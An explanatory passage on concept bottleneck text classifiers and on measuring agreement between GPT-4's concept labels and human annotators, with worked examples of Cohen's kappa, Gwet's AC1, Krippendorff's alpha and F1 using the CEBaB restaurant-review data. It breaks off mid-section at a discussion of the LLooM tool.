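# Agreement between language models and people on the concept labels used in text classifiers

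## What are concept labels, and who assigns them?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as spam and not spam, or rates them, for example from one to five stars. Most modern classifiers go straight from the words to the answer through a neural network with millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a review got two stars. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier with a readable stage in the middle. It first scores the text on a few concepts, which are named properties a person can understand and judge, such as food quality or service. It then computes the final label using only those scores.

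*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) uses the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" as a toy example for a dataset with four concepts: food, ambiance, service and noise. An annotator, meaning whoever assigns the labels, gives each concept a concept label of positive, negative or unknown. Here food is positive, ambiance is positive because of the decor, service is negative, and noise is unknown because the reviewer never mentions it. The classifier needs numbers, so each label becomes a concept score of +1 for positive, −1 for negative or 0 for unknown. This reduces the review to (+1, +1, −1, 0).

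The last stage, the prediction layer, turns the scores into a rating. It is usually linear, which means that it multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it starts from 3 stars and has weights of 0.9 for food, 0.5 for ambiance, 0.5 for service and 0.4 for noise. Then the prediction is

3 + 0.9·(+1) + 0.5·(+1) + 0.5·(−1) + 0.4·(0) = 3.9,

which rounds to four stars, the rating in the toy example. These weights are invented, but not out of thin air. In the real dataset Abraham and colleagues found that a change in the food from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average, against 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise, and a move from −1 to +1 shifts the prediction by twice the weight.

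The sum also explains the prediction by showing that good food added 0.9 stars and the rude waiter took away 0.5. Someone who thinks the service label is wrong can correct it from −1 to +1, which raises the prediction to 4.9.

The name and modern form of the method come from image classification. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade knee x-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify birds. They write the model as f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to concept scores and f maps the scores to the final label. Training g their way requires human concept labels for every training example. For text, such labels are scarce and expensive, partly because an annotator may have to read a whole document to label a single concept. This makes it appealing to give the work to a language model, a system such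 as GPT-4 that produces text in reply to written instructions (the prompt).

### A language model that answers a question about every text

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, used GPT-4 both to choose the concepts and to label texts with them. Their Text Bottleneck Models start with no concepts. In each round, the program finds training texts that look alike under the current concepts but that the prediction layer gets badly wrong. It gives these texts to GPT-4 with their correct labels and requests a concept that would separate them. For example, two sample reviews both praise the food and atmosphere, but one gives five stars while the other complains of a limited menu and gives three. A new concept, "Menu Variety", separates them. GPT-4 then revises the concept's wording, and the program keeps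 the concept only if it improves predictions on a sample of the training texts. After 30 rounds, the classifier has at most 30 concepts.

Each concept is a small codebook entry (a written definition with rules for applying it) and has six parts. The table shows "Build Quality", an entry for product reviews that Ludan and colleagues included in their prompt as an example to follow, beside an invented equivalent for restaurant service.

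| Part | "Build Quality" (product reviews) | An equivalent for service (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Build Quality | Service Quality |
| Description | Craftsmanship, durability and overall construction | How staff treat guests and how well they serve them |
| Question | What does the review say about build quality? | What does the review say about the service? |
| Possible responses | Positive, negative, uncertain, not applicable | The same four |
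| Response guide | Positive: sturdy, good materials. Negative: flimsy, easily broken. Uncertain: vague or mixed. Not applicable: no mention | Positive: friendly, attentive. Negative: rude, neglectful. Uncertain: vague or mixed. Not applicable: no mention |
| Mapping to numbers | +1, −1, 0, 0 | +1, −1, 0, 0 |

The mapping loses some information. A product review that praises the materials and faults the design gets 0, and so does one that never mentions construction. Two annotators can therefore disagree about the label, one answering "uncertain" and the other "not applicable", without changing the score or the prediction. Such disagreements can easily arise because the response guide, in a longer version of the entry that also went into the prompts, lists a review with no mention of build quality under both responses.

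To score a text, the program sends GPT-4 the text and the concept entry and requests an answer in three steps. GPT-4 first copies out snippets of at most ten words that could count as evidence, grouped by the response they would support. It then compares the snippets with the response guide and writes down its reasoning. Last, it picks one of the possible responses, which the mapping turns into a number. For the service question about the lobster review, "rude waiter" would go under negative. GPT-4 might also list "excellent lobster" under positive, but it should discard that snippet in the reasoning step because it is about the food.

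The prompt contains a worked example of this kind of filtering. One product review mentions sturdy packaging and some print flaws; the packaging is not the product, so the sample answer for build quality is "low". Another reviewer is very disappointed and complains of deceptive advertising. Three snippets point towards a low rating, but none concerns construction, and the sample answer is "uncertain" (though "not applicable" would fit at least as well). Ludan and colleagues call the procedure zero-shot because GPT-4 gets no labelled examples of the particular concept it is scoring. If the program cannot read GPT-4's output, it records a 0, which makes a formatting failure indistinguishable from a review that doesn't mention the concept.

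GPT-4 answers these questions for every training text and again for every new text the finished classifier judges. The cost grows with the number of concepts, and thirty concepts with 250 training texts require 7,500 answers. For this reason, Ludan and colleagues mostly kept to 250 training and 250 test texts per dataset. *ClinStructor* (2025), a paper on turning free clinical text into structured data, criticises the method for its expense and its small datasets. It also describes the tests as limited to simple tasks such as sentiment analysis. That criticism is less fair, since the twelve datasets included patents and scientific citations.

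### A language model that labels the training data

*Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents C3M, a framework in which GPT-4 assigns concept labels to training texts. A much smaller language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, learns from these labels to produce its own concept scores, so the finished classifier runs without GPT-4.

Their prompt is much simpler than the one for Text Bottleneck Models. It starts with three statements taken from human labels, one for each possible label. Each statement quotes a review, names a concept and gives its label, such as "positive" for acting. The final line quotes a new review in the same form but ends with a question and an instruction to choose positive, negative or unknown. For the lobster review, that line would quote the sentence and end with a question about how the service is. The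 prompt doesn't describe the concept, include a response guide or request evidence. GPT-4 therefore has to infer whether a slow kitchen counts as bad service, for example, from the word "service" and three examples that may be about other concepts.

For restaurants, Tan and colleagues had 1,755 training reviews with human concept labels and added 2,000 Yelp reviews without any. For films, they deliberately used only 100 labelled training reviews, along with 1,000 unlabelled ones. GPT-4 also proposed more concepts, such as waiting time and menu variety, which increased the restaurant classifier's concepts from four to ten. Only GPT-4 labelled the training reviews for these added concepts.

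Tan and colleagues regard GPT-4's labels as noisy, so they blend them with the human ones. The training program pairs each example with another from the pooled human-labelled and GPT-4-labelled texts and takes a weighted average of the two, giving the original a weight of at least one half. For example, if a review labelled −1 for service is paired with one labelled +1, and the original has a weight of 0.8, the training target is 0.8·(−1) + 0.2·(+1) = −0.6. The program averages the final labels and the smaller model's internal representations of the texts in the same proportion. This is meant to limit the effect of any single wrong label on the smaller model.

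C3M's concept scores also differ from GPT-4's answers in two ways. The prediction layer receives a number for how strongly the smaller model responds to the concept, rather than one of three categories. The smaller model trains on the concept labels and the star ratings together, so its scores depend partly on the human or machine label for service and partly on whatever helps predict the stars.

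De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, tested both roles with one open language model, Mixtral 8x7B. They call the arrangement "generative" when the language model writes labels for another component to learn, and "self-supervised" when its answers serve directly as the concept predictions. The choice changes the effect of a wrong label. In a Text Bottleneck Model, a wrong answer about the lobster review directly affects the prediction for that review. In C3M, it becomes one faulty training example among many. A single error may have little effect there, but the smaller model is likely to learn a mistake that GPT-4 makes every time.

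Concept scores can also be computed without asking questions about the text. In *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) turn each concept and each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use the similarity of the two lists as the score. This takes little compute because each text and each concept is processed only once. They admit that the scores may not align with human reasoning, and they use the final label to correct them. ChatGPT proposes concepts separately for each class, and before training, every concept proposed for a class other than the text's own has its score set to zero. If the lobster review's four stars count as positive, a concept such as "rude staff", proposed for negative reviews, scores zero even if the review complains about the waiter. This correction improves accuracy, but it is hard to call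 the score a judgement about the service when it depends on the review's overall rating.

The arrangements of 2023 are still the usual ones, though GPT-4 is long out of date. According to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), many methods still rely on explicit lists of concepts or on sets that a language model proposes. The main changes are in the kinds of concept used and how far researchers trust the labels. For hate speech and replies to it, *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) replaces free-form descriptions with single adjectives, which it says language models can evaluate well. In *REC-CBM*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the dimensions of a marking rubric as concepts for grading students' written answers. They call rubric labels inherently noisy and subjective, and they treat each score as an imperfect measurement to correct before the prediction layer uses it.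 In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) criticize earlier work with language-model labels for ignoring the labels' uncertainty altogether.

### The human labels in CEBaB

Ludan, Tan and De Santis and their colleagues all tested on CEBaB, one of very few text datasets with human concept labels. To build it, Abraham and colleagues began with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers then rewrote the reviews, each time with a goal for one of the four aspects, and were supposed to leave everything else unchanged. For the lobster review, the goal "service: positive" yields a version with a friendly waiter, and "service: unknown" yields "Excellent lobster and decor." The rewriting expanded the collection to 15,089 texts. The dataset was designed to test methods of explanation, because researchers can use pairs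 of texts that differ in one aspect to measure how much that aspect actually changes a classifier's output.

Five crowdworkers labelled each text for an aspect as positive, negative or "can't tell", which becomes "unknown" in the data, and five rated it from one to five stars. Abraham and colleagues kept a label if at least three of the five chose it, and otherwise marked the text "no majority". The share of labelled texts with no majority ranged from 0.8 per cent for noise to 1.9 per cent for ambiance among the aspects, and was 12 per cent for the star ratings.

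A majority label does not show how many workers disagreed with it. For the review "The food was average, but the service was terrible," three workers called the food negative, one could not tell and one called it positive. The reference label, the human label that researchers compare with a model's, is "negative", just as it would be if all five had agreed.

The dataset is also tidier than ordinary reviews, so agreement figures from its test set probably overstate how well any annotator, human or machine, would agree with others on ordinary reviews. About 85 per cent of the texts are rewrites by people who were told to edit a review so that one aspect would get a particular label, and 99 per cent of the rewrites got the intended label from a majority of annotators. When any text in a family of rewrites had no majority label, Abraham and colleagues put the whole family into the training set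 to keep ambiguous cases out of the test set.

### Crowdworkers, trained coders and experts

The people who assign human labels have very different preparation. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks online, usually after reading short instructions. Abraham and colleagues recruited the 254 crowdworkers for CEBaB from people who had already done good work for them, and paid US$0.35 for each batch of ten examples at the labelling stage. Trained coders learn a codebook, practise on shared texts and discuss their disagreements before they label the study's data. Tan and colleagues' annotators for film reviews were similar to trained coders. Two Master's students familiar with sentiment analysis worked independently, and an expert settled their disagreements. Experts, such as the radiologists who assessed x-rays for Koh and colleagues' image classifier, have professional knowledge that a codebook cannot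 supply.

A paper's name for its annotators may not describe them accurately. The "crowd workers" whom Ludan and colleagues compared with GPT-4 were 98 students in a graduate AI course, who earned extra credit worth one per cent of the course grade for an hour's work. Ludan and colleagues also combined answers differently from CEBaB, recording "uncertain" when the students reached no clear majority. If the students split between positive and negative on a text, GPT-4 would therefore count as agreeing with them if it answered "uncertain", even if no student had given that answer.

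### When a model's labels replace human ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what actually produced a prediction. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible the explanation looks to people.

A concept bottleneck model computes its final label from its concept scores, which helps make its explanations faithful. But an explanation such as "four stars, for the food and in spite of the service" is accurate only if the "service" score tracks what people mean by service. When people assign the concept labels, the scores are tied to that meaning from the start, though the link may be noisy. Koh and colleagues, working with images, could estimate the strength of this link by comparing the classifier's concept scores with human labels on held-out examples. They warned that editing the scores gives no meaningful results when this accuracy is low.

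When a language model assigns the concept labels, a classifier can be trained without any human concept labels, and nothing in the training ensures that the model's labels match the ones people would give. The prediction layer's weights are adjusted only to make the concept scores useful for prediction. If GPT-4 gave the service a low score whenever a reviewer complained about prices, the classifier might still predict the star ratings well, while its explanations looked sensible but blamed the service instead of the prices. People can check for this by labeling a sample of the same texts and comparing their labels with the model's. When Ludan and colleagues did this, GPT-4 agreed closely with the students on restaurant reviews but poorly on news articles.

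## How is agreement measured, and what can the numbers hide?

Ludan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with their students using the share of labels that matched exactly and the correlation between the scores. Other studies use different statistics, and the same set of labels can show high agreement on one and low agreement on another.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. When one annotator's labels are treated as correct, it is called accuracy. It is easy to understand, but an annotator can score well without reading the texts. If four out of five reviews never mention noise, someone who always answers "unknown" will be right four times out of five.

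Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language research, gives the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find Pₑ, take each label in turn, multiply the share of texts to which one annotator gave it by the share to which the other did, and add up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

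Figures from Tan and colleagues show how much the correction can matter. In 2023 they had GPT-4 (which they call ChatGPT) label 5,113 restaurant reviews and 200 film reviews that already had human labels, and they published its accuracy on each concept. They reported how often people used each label but not how often GPT-4 did, so the kappas in the table are estimates that assume GPT-4 used each label exactly as often as people did.

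| Concept | GPT-4's accuracy | Commonest human label | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food (restaurants) | 77.9% | Positive, 40.8% | 0.66 |
| Service (restaurants) | 78.7% | Unknown, 48.2% | 0.66 |
| Ambiance (restaurants) | 69.2% | Unknown, 65.2% | 0.40 |
| Noise (restaurants) | 77.7% | Unknown, 78.7% | 0.37 |
| Acting (films) | 73.0% | Negative, 38.0% | 0.59 |
| Storyline (films) | 64.0% | Negative, 40.0% | 0.44 |
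| Cinematography (films) | 66.5% | Negative, 59.0% | 0.41 |
| Emotional arousal (films) | 60.5% | Negative, 37.0% | 0.40 |

GPT-4's accuracy was almost the same for food and noise. For noise, however, people chose negative for 12.61 per cent of the reviews, positive for 8.64 per cent and unknown for 78.74 per cent, so

Pₑ = 0.1261² + 0.0864² + 0.7874² = 0.6434

κ = (0.777 − 0.6434) / (1 − 0.6434) = 0.37.

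The labels for food are much more evenly spread, so chance agreement is only 0.344. This gives a kappa of (0.779 − 0.344) / (1 − 0.344) = 0.66.

A classifier that always answered "unknown" for noise would have a raw agreement of 78.7 per cent, one percentage point more than GPT-4, but a kappa of 0, because its chance agreement would also be 78.7 per cent. Kappa is the better guide to which labels are useful here, because a constant noise score adds the same amount to every prediction and so cannot help explain why one restaurant got more stars than another.

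The estimates depend heavily on how often GPT-4 is assumed to have answered "unknown". If it gave that answer for only 65 per cent of the reviews and divided the rest as people did, the same accuracy on noise would mean a kappa of about 0.50. If it answered "unknown" for 90 per cent, kappa would be about 0.20. A table of how often each human label coincided with each GPT-4 label would allow kappa to be calculated without this assumption.

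The cinematography counts also look odd. People apparently labelled it negative in 118 of the 200 film reviews. The enlarged collection adds 3,000 reviews labelled by GPT-4 but has only 165 negatives, so GPT-4 labelled cinematography negative in at most 47 of the added reviews. Yet to reach 66.5 per cent accuracy on the original 200, GPT-4 must have labelled it negative in at least 51 of them. Perhaps one of the tables has two columns swapped. A swap would not affect the estimated kappa, which depends only on the sizes of the three shares.

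### More annotators and graded concepts

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of annotators per text by counting the pairs who agree. If m people label a text and nₖ of them choose label k, the agreement on that text is

Pᵢ = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (m(m − 1)).

For the CEBaB review with average food, three workers chose negative, one chose positive and one chose "can't tell". Three of the ten possible pairs of workers agree, so the review's agreement is (3·2 + 1·0 + 1·0) / (5·4) = 0.3. Fleiss' kappa replaces Pₒ in the kappa formula with the average of this value over all texts. To get Pₑ, it pools everyone's labels, squares each label's share and adds up the squares.

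Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same text, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha can be calculated even when the data have gaps, such as when crowdworkers each labelled a different handful of texts. The researcher chooses how much each disagreement counts. For plain categories, two labels are either the same (0) or different (1). For grades, the usual choice is the squared difference, so confusing a 1 with a 3 counts four times as much as confusing a 1 with a 2.

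Alpha is not quite equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label every text with plain categories, though James describes it that way. Alpha pools the two annotators' label frequencies, as the older statistic Scott's pi does, while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate. Apart from a small correction for sample size, alpha and kappa match only if the two annotators have the same label frequencies. They will differ slightly if a language model uses the label "unknown" more often than people do.

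With three-way labels, mistaking positive (+1) for negative (−1) moves the prediction twice as far as mistaking it for unknown (0). Alpha with squared differences gives the larger mistake more weight. But "unknown" in CEBaB means that the reviewer didn't mention the topic, which is not halfway between praise and complaint. Treating the labels as plain categories is better for judging whether the annotators understood the text the same way, and squared differences are better for judging how far their disagreements would move the scores.

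Rare yes-or-no concepts need something else again. Most texts contain no moral rhetoric, for example, and agreement on all those texts can swamp everything else. The F1 score leaves them out:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of texts that both annotators mark "yes", and b and c are the numbers that only one or only the other marks. Suppose people find moral rhetoric in 50 of 1,000 posts. A model that never finds it has a raw agreement of 95 per cent and an F1 of 0. A model that finds 30 of the 50 and wrongly flags 20 others has a raw agreement of 96 per cent, hardly any better, but an F1 of 0.60.

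F1 does not correct for chance, so it can make an annotator look much more accurate than they are when a label is common. Someone who says "yes" to everything gets 0.10 when 5 per cent of the texts contain the concept, but 0.89 when 80 per cent do. With three-way labels, researchers often calculate F1 for each label separately and report the average, called macro-F1.

| Kind of concept | Example | Suitable statistics |
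|---|---|---|
| Binary | Does the post use moral rhetoric? | Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa or alpha for more; F1 for the rarer answer |
| Three-way | Is the service positive, negative or unknown? | The same chance-corrected statistics with plain categories; F1 for each label |
| Graded | How good is the service, from 1 to 5? | Alpha with squared differences, or weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses; Pearson correlation only as an addition |

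### Does kappa correct too much?

Kappa can be very low even when two annotators agree about nearly everything. In an example from Gwet (2008), *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, two raters judge whether each of 125 people has a trait. Both say "yes" for 118 people and they disagree about the other seven, so their raw agreement is 94.4 per cent, yet Fleiss' kappa is −0.03. This is known as the prevalence problem. When one label is very common, the agreement expected by chance is already so high that a few disagreements can bring kappa down to zero or below.

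Gwet argues that kappa overcorrects for chance agreement. Its chance term is the agreement two annotators would reach if they labelled every text at random, each using their usual rate for each label. Real annotators guess only when they are unsure, and a review that says "rude waiter" gives them no reason to guess about the service.

The alternative that Gwet proposes is called AC1. It assumes that an unsure rater tosses a fair coin, so if at least one of two raters is guessing, they agree half the time. How often anyone guesses is impossible to observe, and Gwet approximates it from the balance of the labels. An even split between "yes" and "no" counts as a sign of much guessing, and a lopsided split as a sign of little. If p is the average share of "yes" answers, the chance term becomes

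Pₑ = 2p(1 − p)

and the rest of the formula is the same as kappa's. In the example with 125 people, AC1 is 0.94. For K labels, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the chance term as Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1), where πₖ is the average share of label k.

AC1 has had some support. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) tested several statistics on a series of invented tables. They found that lopsided labels disturbed AC1 less than kappa, although they preferred a different statistic called B. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, helped make AC1 popular. Some researchers have since been criticized for using kappa at all.

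Vach and Gerke (2023) replied in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They note that 2p(1 − p), which AC1 subtracts for chance agreement, is the probability that two independent raters *disagree*. AC1 therefore subtracts less as the labels become more lopsided, even though accidental agreement becomes more likely. In one of their examples, two raters each say "yes" to 90 per cent of cases and never say "no" to the same case. They agree on 80 per cent of cases, the lowest figure possible at those rates, yet kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke also reject Gwet's argument that AC1 is less biased, because Gwet measures bias against a "true" value that comes from the same model of guessing as AC1.

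A calculation with Gwet's equations helps to show what the dispute is about. Suppose two annotators each label 90 per cent of texts correctly, whether or not the concept is present, and make their errors independently. They agree on 82 per cent of texts however common the concept is. When half the texts contain the concept, kappa and AC1 are both 0.64. When only one text in twenty contains it, kappa drops to 0.25 and AC1 rises to 0.76. Kappa's drop is justified because, although the annotators are as skilled as before, their "yes" labels are much less trustworthy. Each annotator now produces about two false alarms for every correct detection.

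There is a strong case against relying on AC1 for concept labels, because the labels are supposed to tell texts apart and AC1 can be higher for a constant answer than for a model's labels. Under the same assumption as before, GPT-4's AC1 on the C3M data is about 0.73 for noise and 0.67 for food, which reverses the order of the kappas. Always answering "unknown" for noise would give an AC1 of 0.76, higher than GPT-4's.

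The prevalence problem still affects recent studies of language models. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two people checked samples of a pipeline's output and judged most of it correct. Kappa was 0.000 for every sample in which one of them gave only the more common answer. The paper attributes this to prevalence and relies instead on AC1 and raw agreement, which were both high. Those figures are reasonable evidence that the two checkers seldom disagreed, but not that both would recognise an error, since one of them never reported any in those samples.

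*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846 for a question that annotators answered "yes" only 11.8 per cent of the time. These figures imply a raw agreement of about 88 per cent, but also that when one annotator said "yes", another said "yes" to the same item only about 48 per cent of the time. Anyone who plans to use the "yes" labels needs to know the second figure, which is not obvious from either coefficient.

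Shankar and Bangdiwala describe an old proposal by Cicchetti and Feinstein to report agreement on each answer separately. For "yes" answers, this figure is the same as F1. In Gwet's example, the raters agree very well about who has the trait (0.97) and not at all about who lacks it (0), and reporting the two figures separately mostly removes the paradox. Another approach is to report several statistics together. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, Cohen's kappa for each pair of judges and raw agreement, because near-universal "no" answers can lower alpha and kappa even when the judges usually match.

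### What correlation misses

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If x and y are the two annotators' scores, with means x̄ and ȳ, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²).

It runs from −1 to 1. Raw agreement can be high even when every text gets the same answer, but this measure is undefined in that case, which makes it useful for concepts that most texts don't mention. However, it fails to detect two problems that affect concept labels.

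Correlation depends only on the numbers that stand for the labels. In a Text Bottleneck Model, "uncertain" and "not applicable" usually both become 0. Suppose people label the service in ten reviews as positive four times, negative twice and "not applicable" four times. GPT-4 gives the same positive and negative labels but answers "uncertain" for the last four. The correlation is a perfect 1, although only 60 per cent of the labels match and kappa is 0.50. This doesn't affect the predictions, but it could mislead a reader of the explanation, since "the reviewer had mixed feelings about the service" and "the reviewer never mentioned it" are different claims. Ludan and colleagues were right to report exact matches too. Unreadable replies also score 0, so they can be mistaken for matches in the same way.

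Correlation also does not detect a consistent difference in strictness. Suppose people rate the service in four reviews as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a more lenient model gives 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is again 1, although none of the scores match. Alpha with squared differences is about 0.71, because it counts the distance between the scores. The correlation would also be 1 if a model squeezed its scores into half the range.

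The prediction layer can often compensate for such a shift. If every service score is one point too high and its weight is 0.5, training lowers the starting value by 0.5, and the predictions stay the same. But the explanation will still show a service score of 4 where a person would give a 3, and someone who corrects that one score to 3 will lower a prediction that didn't need correcting.

### A majority vote or one person?

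Measured agreement also depends on whether the model is compared with one person or with a majority vote. A majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single person. Suppose that five people and a model all label a yes-or-no concept, that each is right 80 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. Any two of the people will agree on 68 per cent of texts. The majority of the five is right about 94 per cent of the time, so the model will agree with it on 77 per cent. A paper that compared the model's agreement with the majority to the agreement between two people would make the model look better than people, even though it is only as accurate as each of them.

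Comparing each person with the majority doesn't fix this if the majority includes that person's own vote. In the same example, a member of the panel agrees with the panel's majority on 81 per cent of texts, which now makes the model look worse than people. A fair comparison leaves one person out, takes the majority of the others, and measures both that person and the model against it. In real data, mistakes tend to fall on the same difficult texts, so the differences are usually smaller than in this example, but they remain.

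Real data show a similar gap between individuals and groups. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for single annotators' 0-to-4 grades was 0.571, while the estimated reliability of the panel's average grade was 0.802. The two numbers are different statistics, but most of the difference arises because averaging removes individual noise.

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022), three annotators judged whether groups of words from a language model were meaningful, and a consolidation step then settled their disagreements. The paper reports agreement between each annotator and the consolidated label. Because each annotator helped produce that label, the reported agreement is probably higher than the agreement between any two annotators.

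*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) measures agreement without a reference label by adding the language model to the pool of human annotators and computing alpha for the mixed group. If alpha is about as high as it was for people alone, the model disagrees with people roughly as much as they disagree among themselves. This idea leads to formal tests of whether a model could replace a human annotator.

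### Averages and verbal labels

An average over concepts can hide one that failed completely. On CEBaB, Ludan and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.759 across the concepts and a median of 0.814. A mean of about 0.76 could come from thirty concepts that all did fairly well, or from twenty-eight at 0.81 and two at zero, in which case an explanation that relied on either of those two would be worthless. Because the mean is lower than the median, the results suggest that a few concepts did much worse than the rest.

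Their results for fake news detection were weaker throughout, with a mean correlation of 0.305, which they attributed mostly to concepts that are hard to measure. One was "Fact Checking", where GPT-4 responded that a text could be fact-checked although it had no access to outside sources. Finding a problem like this requires separate results for each concept. A badly labelled concept also does more damage if the prediction layer gives it a large weight.

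Easy concepts can also raise the average raw agreement without making the classifier's explanations any better. Tan and colleagues considered Wi-Fi as a concept for restaurant reviews, but GPT-4 labelled it "unknown" in 8,065 of 8,113 reviews. An annotator could match 99.4 per cent of those labels by answering "unknown" every time, without reading the reviews. The researchers left such concepts out of their experiments.

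Many papers translate their figures into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the scale as poor for a kappa of zero or less, slight up to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls values above 0.6 acceptable and those above 0.8 strong. The alpha of 0.571 in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* would be "moderate" on the 1977 scale, but it is lower than Krippendorff asks for.

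Descriptions of kappa such as "substantial" can mean little. Dalvi and colleagues asked annotators whether a group of words was meaningful and whether two neighbouring groups could form a meaningful whole. The average kappas were 0.610 and 0.643, and the paper calls both "substantial". But two of the three values behind the 0.610 were 0.604, which rounds to 0.60 and counts as "moderate". Raw agreement was 91.7 per cent on the first question, which had the lower kappa, and 82.1 per cent on the second. This is to be expected, because 87 per cent of the groups were meaningful and kappa discounts the agreement that such an imbalance would produce by chance.

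The scale is even less suitable for AC1. Vach and Gerke object to this use because AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning. On the estimates above, GPT-4's labels for noise would be "fair" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. The labels of someone who always answered "unknown" would also be "substantial" by AC1, though their kappa is zero.

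A model's agreement with people is better compared with how well people agree with one another than with a fixed cut-off, provided that the concept, texts and statistic are the same. For the film reviews, Tan and colleagues report an F1 of 85.74 per cent between their two student annotators, based on exact matches on a set of four linked items. GPT-4's scores of 60.5 to 73.0 per cent are accuracies on single labels, measured against the final human label. Because the two sets of figures measure different things, the gap between GPT-4 and the students could be larger or smaller than it looks.

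## How closely do language models match crowdworkers and experts?

How closely language models match people depends mostly on the concept. When a text states an opinion explicitly, as most restaurant reviews do, models agree with people nearly as often as people agree with one another. Agreement is much lower when the label depends on facts outside the text or on distinctions that take specialist training. Several of the studies don't report how often people agree with one another, so it is unclear whether another person would have matched the human labels more often than the model did.

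### GPT-4 and the graduate students

The most direct evidence about bottleneck classifiers comes from Ludan and colleagues, who had 98 graduate students answer the same concept questions as GPT-4. Only the students could choose "None of the above" when no listed response fitted. The table compares GPT-4's labels with the students' majority labels, with medians describing the typical concept.

| | Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | News articles |
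|---|---|---|
| Exact match, median | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| Exact match, mean | 82.4% | 57.1% |
| Correlation, median | 0.814 | 0.317 |
| Correlation, mean | 0.759 | 0.305 |

For the typical restaurant concept, GPT-4 agreed with the students about 90 per cent of the time. In C3M, also from 2023, it matched only 69 to 79 per cent of the human labels for restaurants. The two tests used different concepts and prompts, and C3M's prompt had no response guide.

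The news articles came from a collection of real and fake stories. The means for this dataset are close to the medians, so the problem extended beyond a few bad concepts. GPT-4 had no outside sources for judging "Fact Checking", and other concepts the program generated for this dataset have the same weakness, including "Non-credible Sources", "Misleading Information" and "unverified sources". To apply "unverified sources", an annotator has to know whether anyone has checked the source, which is seldom clear from the article.

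One sample article reports that Wells Fargo's quarterly profit rose 2 per cent despite a scandal. The dataset labels the article fake, but it reads like ordinary business news, and nothing in it shows whether the profit figure is right. A careful annotator would answer "uncertain" when asked if the article is misleading. Others will guess from the tone, and two annotators who read the article equally well can easily guess differently.

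Ludan and colleagues do not report how often the students agreed with one another, which matters most for the news articles. If pairs of students also agreed only 55 per cent of the time, no annotator could have done much better, and the remedy would be rewriting the concepts. If they agreed 85 per cent of the time, the problem was GPT-4, and the model or the prompt would need to change.

Three of the paper's authors also rated the concepts on six datasets and settled differences by majority vote. They judged 25 per cent of the concepts redundant, 15 per cent to leak the task label, 9 per cent too difficult, 6 per cent subjective and 1 per cent irrelevant. A concept leaks the label when it is nearly the same as the label, as "Overall Restaurant Quality" is in a classifier that predicts star ratings. The ratings varied by dataset, and concepts for classifying the sentiment of poems had high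 rates of almost every problem except irrelevance.

Redundant and leaking concepts also affect the agreement figures. If four of a classifier's concepts are versions of food quality, the average counts agreement about food four times. A leaking concept explains little, but it may be easy to agree on because a review's overall tone is often clearer than its view of any one topic. When Ludan and colleagues trained the restaurant classifier five times, the two most accurate versions both contained leaking concepts.

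The low figure for subjectivity is only partly reassuring, because annotators who see only the article cannot answer some objective questions, such as whether a source is verified.

### Two researchers and GPT-3.5

Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Induction*, measured how well people agreed with one another. Their program, LLooM, helps analysts explore large collections of text. A language model proposes concepts, each defined by a question, and then scores every text on them. These concepts and scores are much like those of a Text Bottleneck Model, although LLooM is not a classifier.

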